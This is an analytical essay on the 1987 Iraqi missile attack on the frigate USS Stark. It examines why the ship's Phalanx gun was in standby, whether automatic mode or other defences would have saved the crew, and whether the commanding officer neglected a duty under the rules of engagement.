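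The released findings do not show how long the gun had been in standby or who had put it there. In the executive summary, the sentence about the gun is blacked out after the words "having not". The missing words may describe the failure to bring the gun to manual mode, which appears elsewhere, or something the released text does not mention. The four findings directly after those on the gun's maintenance are entirely blacked out. These findings, or Sharp's blacked-out opinions, could explain why the gun was in standby or give his view of whether it would have worked. Trost also sent some recommendations to the Naval Sea Systems Command for action, but their content is blacked out. They may have concerned the Phalanx or other equipment on the ship that had problems.

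### The condition of the gun

The gun had a fault when Stark left port on the morning of 17 May. It had been intermittently failing number five of its system operability tests. Technicians eventually traced the failures to an improperly connected wire in the elevation resolver circuit, which reports how far up or down the gun is pointing. An error in that signal could spoil the aim, but the released findings do not show whether the fault was bad enough to do so, or whether it was present at 21:09.

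Brindel and the head of the combat systems department both knew about the failed tests, but they did not send a casualty report, which tells higher command that a ship's equipment has broken down or is not fully working. Brindel explained that his combat systems officer had told him the gun was operational in "Battle Short" mode, and that the part they believed to be defective was on order. Battle Short overrides a machine's protective cut-outs so that it keeps running in combat despite a fault. It applies in addition to the standby, manual or automatic setting.

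Neither reason is very reassuring. If the officers were relying on Battle Short, they already had cause to doubt that the gun would run normally. The fault turned out to be a misconnected wire, so they had probably ordered a part that the gun did not need. The crew believed the gun would work in combat even though they had not found the cause of the symptom they saw.

The missing casualty report explains some of the confusion in the press. A few days after the attack, press reports quoted unnamed Navy technicians as saying that the frigate had sailed with its Phalanx needing a computer part that was unavailable. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that he had no evidence for this, because the ship's routine readiness report on the day of the attack mentioned no problem with the gun. Both were partly right, since a part was on order but the ship had not reported the fault. Brindel's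 public assurance that the defences were "fully operational" matched what his ship had told the Navy, but it left out the tests the gun had failed. The crew had also not reported the broken automatic tracker for the air-search radar.

The crew were also more than three weeks late in calibrating the gun. The maintenance schedule called for a monthly pre-action calibration, in which the crew fires the gun to check and adjust its aim, but they had last fired it on 22 March, 56 days before the attack. Sharp found that the crew wrongly believed they could fire the Phalanx for training or calibration only in an area approved for gunnery services. The Middle East Force's operation order had no procedure for requesting gunnery targets, because none were available in the Gulf. Given that belief, the crew had little prospect of calibrating the gun while the ship stayed there.

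Maintenance was poor, but the crew completed all but three of the scheduled maintenance actions on the combat systems for the weeks of 27 April and 4 May. The Naval Institute article, whose author had unclassified excerpts from Sharp's report, found no evidence that the Phalanx was inoperable. Covacevich Castex notes that congressional investigators had heard of a series of faults several weeks before the attack, but he thinks the gun more likely failed to detect the missiles because of the direction they came from than because of a fault. On this evidence, the gun's reliability was doubtful, but it may well have been able to fire.

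### Policy, neglect or a defective gun

If a commanding officer chooses a setting as a matter of policy, we can ask whether the policy was reasonable given what he knew. In Bahrain, Brindel defended his policy by giving a reason for choosing manual over automatic. But that reason does not explain why the gun was in standby. If the ship's normal setting was manual, as he said, then the gun was less ready on the night of the attack than he himself expected. Someone must have left it in standby or thought that a different rule applied.

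The second possibility is plausible because Brindel thought the ship was in Condition III Yellow, while his watch officers thought it was in White. If White allowed the gun to be in standby, the watch may have been following the orders they thought they had, and the fault would lie in how those orders reached them. If both grades called for manual mode, someone at the console or supervising it had neglected to set the gun. The released findings do not connect either grade with a Phalanx setting. The best evidence would be the ship's written instructions for the gun.

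The crew's actions after Moncrief noticed the aircraft's turn at 21:07 are easier to judge. He began to prepare other defences, but the gun stayed in standby, so the crew used neither its automatic nor its manual mode. A policy of avoiding automatic fire would not have required this, because in manual mode the gun could have searched for and tracked the missiles while a person decided whether to fire.

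The gun's defect might have made it fail in any mode, which would weaken the claim that the setting caused the deaths. But this would not make standby a sensible choice, because Brindel believed the gun would work in Battle Short, and nothing in the released findings suggests that anyone put it in standby because of the fault. The failure to report the defect came from a separate decision that Brindel and the head of the combat systems department made before the ship sailed.

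That department head may have been Moncrief. The Navy blacked out the name in the finding, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, Moncrief was the ship's weapons officer. If he was the department head, he knew while on watch that the gun had been failing a test. He would then have had reason to check its state early in the evening and to have other defences ready in case it failed.

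## Testing whether automatic mode would have stopped the missiles

We usually blame people for a harm they failed to prevent only if what they failed to do would have prevented it. Suppose a lifeguard wanders off and a swimmer drowns too far out for anyone to reach in time. The lifeguard's absence did not cause the death, but it was still neglect, because the lifeguard had a duty to watch every swimmer and could not have known that this one would be out of reach.

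The same distinction applies to Stark. We can say that leaving the Phalanx in standby caused the 37 deaths only if we can show that a ready gun would have stopped the missiles. A weaker claim is that a ready gun would have improved the crew's chances. The officers neglected the ship's defence if a careful officer, knowing what they knew at the time, would have readied the gun, whether or not it would have stopped the missiles.

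### The time available

The U.S. Naval Institute article puts the first launch 22.5 nautical miles (41.7 km) from the ship. At 315 metres a second, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound, the Exocet would have reached the ship in about 132 seconds. At the 600 miles an hour given by the Los Angeles Times, it would have taken about 155 seconds. The faster speed is the harder test because it leaves the ship less time to respond. Another U.S. Naval Institute article puts the second launch at 15.5 nautical miles, which gives a flight of about 91 seconds at the faster speed.

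The table applies the faster speed to the gun's operating ranges, which come from NavWeaps.

| Missile's distance from the ship | Time to impact | What a gun in automatic mode should do |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 nautical miles (first launch) | 132 seconds | Nothing yet |
| 10 nautical miles | 59 seconds | Detect the missile |
| 5 nautical miles | 29 seconds | Lock on with its second radar |
| 2 nautical miles | 12 seconds | Open fire |
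| 1.5 km | Just under 5 seconds | Fire at its effective range |

MaritimeQuest's *Oliver Hazard Perry Class Guided Missile Frigates Armament* lists one Phalanx gun for ships of this class, so there was no second Phalanx to fire if the first missed. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun could fire about 240 rounds while the missile crossed the last 1.5 km.

The Navy spokesman said a cold start took five to six minutes. If the gun had been off, the watch would therefore have had to switch it on by about 21:03, when Moncrief was telling the operations specialist to wait before warning the pilot. Switching it on after the first launch would have been too late.

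The gun was in standby, though, and no published figure gives the time needed to change the setting from there, but we can work out how much time the watch had. If they had started changing the setting at the first launch, they had 73 seconds before the missile came within the gun's detection range and about 120 seconds before the gun should have opened fire. If they had started at 21:05, when the aircraft turned towards the ship, they had about three minutes before the missile came within detection range. If the change took seconds rather than minutes, as seems likely, the watch had enough time even at 21:07, when Moncrief noticed the turn.

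The crew did not have enough time to ready the gun if they waited until they knew about a missile. According to a Pentagon timeline in the Los Angeles Times (1987), they locked a fire control radar on to the aircraft about five seconds before the first hit, when the missile would have been only 1.6 km away. To be useful, the order to ready the gun had to come in response to the aircraft's behaviour.

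Officials quoted by Thompson, including a retired admiral, thought the ship could hardly have defended itself in the one minute they believed it had. Their estimate fits the early belief that the pilot had fired from 12 miles, a distance a missile would cover in about 70 seconds. The launch range reported later nearly doubles that time, although the watch did not know that missiles were on their way.

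Manual mode might have been enough if someone had been at the panel. If the gun recommended firing when its second radar locked on, an operator would have had about 17 seconds before the missile reached the range at which the gun normally opens fire. The Los Angeles Times' sources also thought that an alarm in manual mode would have left enough time to shoot. But the operator was away, and someone else would have had to notice the signal and reach the panel. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes such guns as built to respond automatically, faster than people can react. Automatic mode would also have let Stark's gun fire with no one at the panel.

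### The angle of attack

Rear Admiral Sharp found that both missiles came from approximately 270 degrees true. The ship was steering 300 degrees, so they arrived about 30 degrees off the port bow. The Phalanx on this class stands on the hangar roof near the stern, and the superstructure blocks part of its field of fire ahead. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the missiles came in near the limit of the gun's arc and may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. The article does not give the limit in degrees, and the Navy has not published a figure for Stark.

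Other evidence puts the missiles a little further inside the arc. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988), a Naval Sea Systems Command paper, gives the first missile's path into the hull as 35 degrees off the port bow. In two radio calls reproduced in the U.S. Navy's Sharp report, Stark's crew told the pilot that the ship was on a bearing of 078 and then 076 degrees from him. Reversing those bearings puts the aircraft at 258 and 256 degrees from the ship, or 42 to 44 degrees off the bow. The calls were hurried, and the aircraft may have been on a slightly different bearing when it fired, but near the edge of a blind zone a difference of 5 or 10 degrees could determine whether the gun was able to fire at the missiles.

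The crew could have removed the doubt by turning the ship. A turn of 60 degrees to starboard, from 300 degrees to due north, would have put the missiles directly on the port beam. The time for a steady turn is the length of the arc divided by the ship's speed:

time = turning radius × angle in radians ÷ speed

No source gives Stark's turning rate, so this estimate assumes a speed of 20 knots (10.3 metres a second) and a turning radius of two and a half ship's lengths, or about 340 metres. At that speed and radius, a turn of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) takes about 35 seconds. With another 15 seconds for the order and for the rudder to take effect, the turn would have taken about 50 seconds. At half that turning rate, it would have taken about 85 seconds.

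The crew had 103 seconds from the launch to complete the turn before the gun's second radar should have locked on. At the faster rate they could have waited about 50 seconds before giving the order, but at the slower rate less than 20. A turn ordered when Moncrief noticed the aircraft's change of course could therefore have finished in time, but only just. One ordered at 21:05 would have finished with time to spare. Half the turn might also have been enough, since it would have put the missiles about 60 degrees off the bow.

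Sharp found that the crew kept Stark on a course of 300 degrees from first radar contact until the second hit. Representative Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the ship should have turned broadside to bring all its radar and weapons into action, according to Time. Turning broadside also makes a ship a longer target and usually strengthens its radar echo, so it would have made sense only if the crew also readied the weapons that the turn uncovered. Without a turn, automatic mode might have left a working gun pointing at the ship's own superstructure.

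### Detection and aim

The ship's other sensors did not warn the watch of the missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that both the air-search radar and the radar warning receiver should have detected them. But an Exocet is only 14 inches across, a small target for radar, and the article says the pilot may have tried to jam the receiver.

It also describes trials off Puerto Rico on 14 May, three days before the attack, in which the Navy tested a cruiser and a frigate of Stark's class against simulated Exocets. The Navy was confident that the frigate's sensors could follow missiles coming in a single wave from one direction, the kind of attack Stark faced. But the ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missiles, and the defences were rated only "adequate" against the latest version of the Exocet.

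These failures would not have disabled the Phalanx, which has its own radar. They are only weak evidence that this radar would have failed too, because it was designed for small, fast targets at short range. The article also claims that the gun began to search for targets even in standby, and that nothing indicates it detected the missiles. If its radar was searching and missed both missiles, automatic mode would have changed nothing, since the gun cannot fire at a target it has not found. But the article gives no evidence that the radar was searching, and nobody was at the panel to see whether it detected anything.

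The gun might also have detected the missiles but missed them because of its wiring fault and overdue calibration. It corrects its aim as it fires, so it might have been able to compensate for a small, constant error, but an intermittent one would have been harder to correct in the few seconds available.

Darwin reports that the Phalanx, under local control, was the only part of the ship's combat system still working after the fire. The gun is therefore unlikely to have been broken on the night of the attack, though it could still have missed the missiles.

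According to NavWeaps, the Navy installed a prototype of the gun on a former destroyer in the 1970s and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. The gun shot all of them down. In trials on another destroyer in 1977, it picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. These results show that the gun could stop missiles under test conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how a badly maintained gun would perform against an attack from near the edge of its arc.

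### Chaff as an alternative

Chaff did not depend on the gun's arc, wiring or calibration, and it had a much better combat record than guns. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, covers attacks from 1967 onwards. Decoys and similar measures defeated every missile against which crews used them, while guns and defensive missiles had only one confirmed success. In one battle off Syria in 1973, Israeli boats used chaff to decoy all eight missiles fired at them.

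The comparison is a little unfair to the Phalanx, because most of the guns in Schulte's cases were manually controlled. The missiles fired in 1973 were also older Soviet ones, not Exocets. But a commander choosing a single measure based on the combat record available in 1987 would have had good reason to choose chaff.

Stark's crew needed about 45 seconds to arm the chaff launchers and finished only seconds before the first hit. If Moncrief had sent someone on deck when he learned of the first lock-on at 21:02, the launchers would have been ready more than three minutes before the first missile left the aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a full cloud could then form within seconds and might have worked even if the crew fired it very late. They might even have used it against the second missile, which arrived 20 to 30 seconds after the first, but only if someone in the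 combat information center had reacted almost at once to the first impact and understood that another missile was coming.

### What each missile did

The two missiles followed almost the same path into the port side, and Darwin puts the entry holes about 8 feet apart. The first missile's warhead did not explode, but the missile broke into two large pieces, which cut the port fire main (the pipe that supplies water for firefighting) and carried burning propellant through the crew's sleeping quarters and across the ship. Much of the propellant ended up in the chief petty officers' quarters, about 80 feet from the entry hole. The second missile's warhead exploded a few feet inside the hull.

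According to the U.S. Navy's Sharp report, the first missile did more damage than the second because it carried its burning propellant further into the ship, while the second vented some of its heat outwards. The report estimates that each missile brought in about 300 pounds of propellant. The second U.S. Naval Institute article gives 120 pounds for the first missile, but this may not be the total, because Darwin uses nearly the same number for the propellant that the missile scattered along the later part of its path.

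Sharp found that three men in the chiefs' quarters appeared to have died from the heat or flame of the first missile, so the U.S. Naval Institute account cannot be entirely right in attributing the casualties to the second. But three men found near a hatch were wearing emergency breathing devices, so the first impact had not killed them outright. Most of the dead were in the forward sleeping compartment, where both missiles spilled propellant and the second exploded. The released findings do not separate those deaths by missile.

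If the gun had stopped only the first missile, the second would still have exploded among sleeping sailors. The men in the chiefs' quarters might have lived, and the fire would probably not have spread so far so quickly. But sailors in the forward compartment would have lost the 20 to 30 seconds between the hits, when some of them may have begun to escape.

If automatic mode had stopped only the second missile, the crew would have avoided the blast and the large hole that fed air to the fire. Darwin also blames the explosion for killing several experienced damage control sailors and destroying valves that the crew needed to isolate the broken fire main. More men would probably have survived, but they would still have faced a severe fire with their water supply cut. An Exocet hit HMS Sheffield, a British destroyer, in the Falklands in 1982. According to the second U.S. Naval Institute article,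 its warhead did not explode, like that of the first missile to hit Stark, but the ship was still lost. Across Schulte's cases, it took an average of 1.2 hits to put a ship out of action and 1.8 to sink it.

The two accounts are therefore compatible if one is about damage to the ship and the other about deaths among the crew. Stopping the first missile would probably have prevented more damage but fewer deaths than stopping the second.

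The gap between the missiles would have helped the gun. If the gun had destroyed the first a kilometre from the ship, the second would still have been about 28 seconds away, close to the point where the gun's second radar should lock on. But a blind zone that hid the first missile would very likely have hidden the second, and a bad elevation signal could have made the gun miss both. The gun would therefore have been more likely to stop both missiles or neither than if the two engagements had been independent.

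### The House committee's conclusion

The House Armed Services Committee concluded that Stark could not have ruled out a hit, but that measures the crew did not use could have made one less likely. Aspin described the crew's failures as "errors of omission", according to a news story on the same page as Stars and Stripes' *Robertson avoided combat vets say* (1987). He called the findings preliminary because the committee still lacked the top officers' testimony, though that testimony matters much more for judging fault than for determining whether the ship could have avoided being hit.

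The first half of the conclusion is well supported. To rule out a hit, the crew would have had to stop the pilot before he fired. MaritimeQuest gives the range of the ship's Standard missiles as 17 nautical miles, and he fired his first missile from 22.5. On those figures, Stark could not have shot the aircraft down in time, even with permission. An earlier radio warning might have turned him away, but he might not have heard it. Once a missile was in the air, the crew had to rely on defences that could each fail.

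Schulte offers a rough test by comparing ships that could have defended themselves but did not, which he called defendable, with ships that actively defended themselves. If each of the two missiles has a chance *p* of hitting, independently of the other, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Ships in Schulte's data | Chance that one missile hits | Chance of at least one hit from two |
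|---|---|---|
| Defendable, all years | 68% | 90% |
| Defended, all years | 26% | 46% |
| Defendable, after 1982 | 63% | 86% |
| Defended, after 1982 | 45% | 70% |

The last column, calculated from Schulte's rates, suggests that an active defence would have substantially reduced the chance of a hit, but only to somewhere between about 50 and 70 per cent. That is very close to what the committee said. However, the sample is small and includes the attack on Stark itself. In a later update, the Center for Maritime Strategy found a larger difference for 2006 to 2023, when missiles hit every defendable target and no defended one, but cautioned that there were too few cases for firm conclusions.

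Schulte's figures also cover every kind of defence, and decoys account for most of the successes, so we cannot use them to estimate what the Phalanx would have done alone. To stop a missile, the Phalanx needed the missile to be inside its arc, its radar to find it, and its bullets to hit. If each of these had a 75 per cent chance, a figure invented for illustration, the gun would have stopped a given missile about 42 per cent of the time. If the ship had turned so that the missile was certain to be inside the arc, the chance would have risen to about 56 per cent.

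Automatic mode could therefore have saved some or all of the 37 men, but the evidence does not show that it probably would have. The causal case is stronger for all the measures the crew left unused, because an early turn, chaff and a ready gun would together have given them a much better chance than the gun alone. These doubts do not rebut the charge of neglect, because the officers did not know where the missiles would come from or that a wire was misconnected.

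## Deciding whether the commanding officer had a duty to switch the gun on

Brindel can have neglected a precaution only if he had a duty to take it. His orders gave him a duty to protect the ship, but no released order specified how he should set the Phalanx. We therefore have to work out what the general duty required, given what he had been told about the danger and his reasons for not letting the gun fire by itself.

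### The rules in force

Stark's rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a unit may use force, came from the Middle East Force's standing operation order and a message of 21 August 1986. According to the parts quoted in the U.S. Navy's Sharp report, a commander had "not only the right, but also the responsibility to take all possible measures" to protect his unit. Neither the rules nor any gap in them was to prevent him from defending the ship against an attack or an imminent threat of one. Any force he used had to be necessary and proportional.

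The word "responsibility" made protecting the ship a duty as well as a power. A more sensible reading of "all possible measures" is that the commander had to take the measures that the known danger called for and that his crew could keep up, so he had to do more as he learned more about the danger. The phrase cannot have meant every measure at every moment, because a crew can't stay at battle stations for weeks.

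The rules also set out the sequence of radio request, warning and further action that Stark's watch began too late. The Navy has blacked out most of the further steps. The rules required commanders not to stop after one step, and included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

So a commander could use force on hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack was imminent, without waiting for a missile to hit his ship. But the released rules do not define those signs, and a pilot more than 20 miles away in the dark gives few of them. A crew that followed the sequence would learn more about the pilot at each step, so they had a reason to start early.

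### What the ship had been told

The force's staff described the danger more specifically in two messages about the Iraqi flights of 13 and 14 May. On 14 May, they said they expected more such flights at a low to moderate rate over the next two weeks. On 16 May, they reported that the flights had gone south of latitude 27°30′ north and highlighted the possibility of an indiscriminate attack. On the morning of 17 May, Iraqi aircraft flew two more attack profiles, south of Farsi Island.

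Stark was at 26°47′ north when the missiles hit. A minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so the ship was 43 miles south of the line in the second message. That is slightly more than the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles. At 20:15 Brindel reminded Moncrief that the flights were moving south, so he had understood this himself.

The messages reported that pilots who often fired at unidentified radar echoes were now flying much closer to where Stark patrolled, though they did not predict an attack on an American ship. Good relations between Washington and Baghdad were little protection against an indiscriminate attack, in which the pilot doesn't know or check whose ship he is firing at.

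At the February briefing, the officer who explained the rules also told the ship's leaders that ships had to tell unknown aircraft who and where they were, to reduce the chance of an indiscriminate attack. Brindel's superiors had therefore told him about both the danger and a first defence against it, which was to warn aircraft by radio. This makes the duty to warn much clearer than any duty to put the gun in automatic mode.

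The U.S. Naval Institute article on the attack suggests that the same briefing may have encouraged too much restraint. Stark's crew were newcomers, and they adopted the veterans' belief that the AWACS and its data links covered the air picture. This may explain why the watch was so relaxed, but it is a weak excuse for the commanding officer. At 20:55, Brindel asked why his own radar did not show an aircraft that others were tracking, so he evidently did not want to rely only on their data.

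### Whether any rule fixed the setting

None of the released rules or findings prescribes a setting for the Phalanx, either on routine patrol or when an aircraft approaches. Such a rule may still have existed. The Navy blacked out two of the nine extracts from the rules of engagement in the Sharp report, as well as several findings about the ship's combat systems. The part of the report on those systems covers "combat systems doctrine", according to its introduction, but the released findings contain no doctrine for the gun.

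The ship probably had written instructions on such matters. Sharp cites page 4-16 of an exhibit for the executive officer's authority to direct the tactical action officer. The page number suggests a document with several chapters, possibly the ship's orders for fighting from the combat information center. If those orders gave a Phalanx setting for each grade of Condition III, they would be better evidence of the commanding officer's duty than anything now public.

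Sharp found that neither Moncrief nor the fire control technician brought the gun to manual mode, but he did not write that they had failed to bring it to automatic. This is the best clue to what the Navy expected. Brindel also told reporters that manual was the ship's normal setting. These statements suggest that manual mode was the standard for a ready gun, at least until an attack was imminent. No released evidence suggests that Brindel disobeyed an order by not putting the gun in automatic mode.

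### The case for leaving automatic mode off

According to the Los Angeles Times, Brindel said at his press conference in Bahrain that the rules treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and that he could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent. This supports his worry about what the gun might do to low-flying aircraft in automatic mode, because its computer tests an object's course and speed but not the pilot's intent. A commander who selects automatic mode decides in advance to treat anything that passes those tests as a threat. That is safe for an Exocet, but not for a friendly pilot who flies low over the ship out of curiosity or by mistake. If the rules required someone to judge hostile intent before firing on an aircraft, leaving the gun unattended in automatic mode could break them.

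The released rules do not contain the statement that Iraqi aircraft were friendly, though it may be in the parts the Navy blacked out. The AWACS crew's label only partly supports Brindel, because the crew had also called the aircraft "unidentified", according to the Los Angeles Times. Assuming the aircraft was friendly was a good reason not to shoot, but not to skip the request for identification, which the rules required for unidentified aircraft that might be hostile.

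Brindel gave another reason in July 1988, the day after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In an interview reprinted by Time, he said that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian Boeing 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca, probably in 1985, after an AWACS crew passed false information to the ship's captain. He said the Navy had drilled the story into every commander in the Gulf, and that senior defence officials had urged extreme restraint towards unknown aircraft. He did not remember which ship, and the Navy could not immediately confirm the account.

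We should treat this story with caution, because Brindel had left the Navy in disgrace and the shootdown gave him a chance to present his restraint in a better light. But his claim about the Navy's attitude is believable even if he got some details wrong, because the U.S. Naval Institute article also describes a force afraid of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

In the near miss, the danger to the 747 came from a person ordering a long-range missile launch on bad information, so the story is a good argument for checking an aircraft's identity before firing a Standard missile. It is only a weak argument against leaving the Phalanx in automatic mode, because the gun opens fire at about two miles and an airliner normally cruises above 30,000 feet, or about five nautical miles up.

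If AWACS information had once nearly caused a disaster, a commander also had good reason to get his own radar picture and to ask the pilot who he was. Brindel was in his cabin and did not know that his ship had the aircraft on radar. He never had to decide whether to fire at it, so restraint does not explain his inaction in the last ten minutes.

Harry Summers, a retired army colonel and writer on strategy, made the strongest public defence of Brindel in *Stark Tragedy*. He argued that Brindel was right to have the gun in "remote-manual" and would have been derelict if he had put it in automatic. Summers wrote that the rules aimed to avoid diplomatic incidents, and that automatic mode would have made the ship more likely to shoot down one of the many friendly aircraft in the area. He began from the principle, taken from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, that a critic must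 consider everything the commander knew and ignore what he could not have known, especially the outcome.

Summers also argued that past experience gave Brindel no reason to expect an attack. About 230 ships of other nations had been attacked since 1980, but no American warship had been. Iraqi and Iranian pilots had often locked their radars on to American ships, and all of them had turned away when warned. Summers concluded that only the leaders in Washington and the fleet had been forewarned.

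Clausewitz's principle is right, but it doesn't lead to that conclusion. Brindel knew about the flights further south, had heard the warnings about indiscriminate attack, and knew by about 20:45 that an aircraft was flying an attack profile towards his ship. His crew had been forewarned too. In the earlier cases where pilots turned away, ships had warned them in time, but on 17 May the first missile was in the air before Stark's crew made their first call.

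A bigger problem for the argument is that Summers defended manual mode, but Sharp found that the gun was in standby that night. Even a complete defence of manual mode would not excuse that setting.

### What a ready ship could do without firing

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, which quotes Sharp's unclassified report, he considered the rules "sufficient" for Stark to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend itself before being hit. This is one of the opinions missing from the 2018 release, but it is consistent with the released text of the rules, which clearly allowed a ship to act before an attack.

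The article's author replied that having authority to act is different from being expected to use it. Commanders may also have found their authority less clear than Sharp did, because the Navy revised the rules after the attack to clarify it, according to a later U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement. These points are a reasonable defence for hesitating to shoot, but a poor one for not preparing the ship to shoot, because most preparations harm nobody.

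The best test of whether Stark's crew could have prepared to defend the ship is the destroyer Coontz's encounter with an Iraqi Mirage three days earlier. Coontz's crew hailed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship, and readied a missile and the chaff, but did not fire. They served in the same force as Stark's crew, under the same rules and with the same fear of an incident, so neither the rules nor that fear can have made such preparations impossible.

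The aircraft that attacked Stark was 39 miles away at about 21:04. If Stark's crew had then done what Coontz did, they would have had about three minutes before the first launch. By the earlier estimates, they could have turned the ship and prepared the chaff with more than a minute to spare. The pilot might still have fired, but the ship would have been much better prepared.

The comparison is limited because it relies on a single encounter, and the article gives neither the time of day nor the destroyer's state of readiness when the aircraft appeared. The encounter shows that a crew could do a great deal to get ready while keeping human control over the decision to fire. It is not evidence that other ships used automatic mode, because the article does not mention a Phalanx on Coontz.

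On Stark, there were several such steps between standby and automatic mode. The watch could have:

- brought the operator back to the Phalanx panel, or given the job to someone else;
- put the gun in manual mode;
- turned the ship so that the superstructure did not block the gun;
- armed the chaff launchers;
- locked a fire control radar on to the aircraft, which the U.S. Naval Institute article says the pilot could not have ignored.

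The last of these, locking a fire control radar on to the aircraft, carried some diplomatic risk because a pilot may take it as a threat. Stark's crew were not used to doing it; according to the ship's reports to the Middle East Force, they had not locked on to any aircraft since joining the force. The other steps posed almost no risk to a friendly pilot, so a commander afraid of shooting down the wrong aircraft had no reason to avoid them.

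The state of the ship's other weapons also suggests that fear of automatic fire was not the main reason the Phalanx was in standby. The .50-calibre machine guns needed a person to fire them, yet according to the U.S. Naval Institute article they were unloaded and the gunner's mate assigned to them was lying down. Low readiness throughout the ship explains the unloaded guns, the unarmed chaff and the idle Phalanx better than a deliberate policy on automation does.

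### Accidents with the gun after 1987

Two later accidents help us judge whether Brindel's fear was realistic, although he could not have known about either of them.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at American and British warships that were shelling Faylakah Island. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship, which was two to three miles away. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt. A missile from the British destroyer HMS Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm.

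Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, and the U.S. Department of Defense attributes the burst to a malfunction. Jarrett belonged to the same class as Stark, so the incident is evidence that a Phalanx in automatic mode could fire at the wrong target. But the gun fired at a cloud of chaff, not at an aircraft, and it did harm because another ship was within a few miles. Stark was alone on its station. The nearest vessel mentioned in Sharp's released findings is a merchant ship six miles away, which a rescue helicopter's crew came across while looking for Stark later that night.

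The same attack offers some support for keeping a gun in standby. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, Missouri's four Phalanx guns were in standby until the crew switched them to automatic because of the incoming missile. None of the four fired. This American crew waited for a warning even in open war, four years after the attack on Stark. Standby can be reasonable if someone is ready to switch the gun to automatic.

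The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's altitude as 700 feet and its speed as 340 knots. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

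Japanese investigators blamed the crew, although people had at first suspected a mechanical failure. The gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). Japan's chief of naval operations also ruled out mechanical failure, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*.

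None of these accounts specifies which mode the gun was in. An order to fire suggests manual mode, but the officer may have been ordering the crew to let the gun engage automatically. In either case a person began the engagement, so the gun had not been left in automatic mode and picked out a passing aircraft by itself.

The accident supports Brindel's technical point that a Phalanx can shoot down a harmless aircraft flying low. How strongly it supports him depends partly on the length of the tow line, which American officials gave as about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official as 100 metres. If the line was only 100 metres long, the gun may have failed to distinguish the aircraft from the target, but if it was 2.5 miles long, the gun was aiming well away from the target and the crew should have been able to see this.

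The attack on Stark also shows that requiring a human order is only a partial safeguard, because it depends on the person giving the order knowing what the gun is aimed at. A commander who chooses manual mode to protect friendly aircraft therefore needs a trained operator at the panel who has good information about what is around the ship. Nobody was at Stark's panel, so the ship lacked both the speed of automatic mode and the human judgment that was supposed to justify not using it.

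### Weighing a hit against a wrongful shootdown

We can compare the two dangers with a simple calculation. Suppose an aircraft is approaching and the commander can choose between automatic mode and standby. Automatic mode is justified when:

*p* × *q* × loss from a hit > (1 − *p*) × *r* × loss from a wrongful shootdown

Here *p* is the chance that the pilot will attack, *q* is the chance that the gun stops the attack, and *r* is the chance that the gun fires on the aircraft if it is harmless. The left side is the expected loss that automatic mode prevents, and the right side is the expected loss it causes. If the two losses are equally bad, they cancel out, and *r* must be less than *pq* ÷ (1 − *p*).

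The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody measured these chances for Stark, and *q* is 0.5 throughout. The first value of *p* comes from the 330 Iraqi anti-shipping missions that the U.S. Naval Institute article counts in the nine months before the attack. None of them had hit an American warship, so adding the attack on Stark gives a rate of 1 in 331. A commander could have reached almost the same figure beforehand with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. It adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of missions, which gives 1 in 332.

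The second value is based on treating Stark like any other ship an Iraqi pilot might find on his radar. The 330 missions hit 40 ships, about one for every eight missions. The third value, 0.2, is a guess at the chance of attack after the aircraft had locked on to Stark and turned towards it.

| Basis for the chance of attack | *p* | Highest acceptable *r* if the losses are equal | Highest acceptable *r* if a wrongful shootdown is ten times worse |
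|---|---|---|---|
| Any Iraqi anti-shipping mission | 1 in 331 | 1 in 660 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Ships hit per mission | 40 in 330 | 1 in 14.5 | 1 in 145 |
| After the lock-on and the turn | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8 (0.125) | 1 in 80 |

With the first value, Brindel's policy looks sensible. On an ordinary day, automatic mode would have been worthwhile only if the gun fired on fewer than 1 in 660 harmless aircraft. No commander could have been confident of that with pilots flying past every day. By the time the aircraft had locked on and turned, the acceptable risk was more than 80 times higher. The defence of Brindel's usual policy and the criticism of the watch's inaction can both be right because they apply to different moments.

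The first value is probably too low for the evening of 17 May, even before the turn. Many of the 330 missions must have taken place far from any American ship, and we need the chance of attack by an aircraft flying an attack profile towards one. The second value may be too high, because Stark was outside both war zones and most of the ships Iraq hit were probably inside them. A careful officer who knew what Brindel knew at 20:45 might have put the chance somewhere between the two, but we can't be more exact from this evidence.

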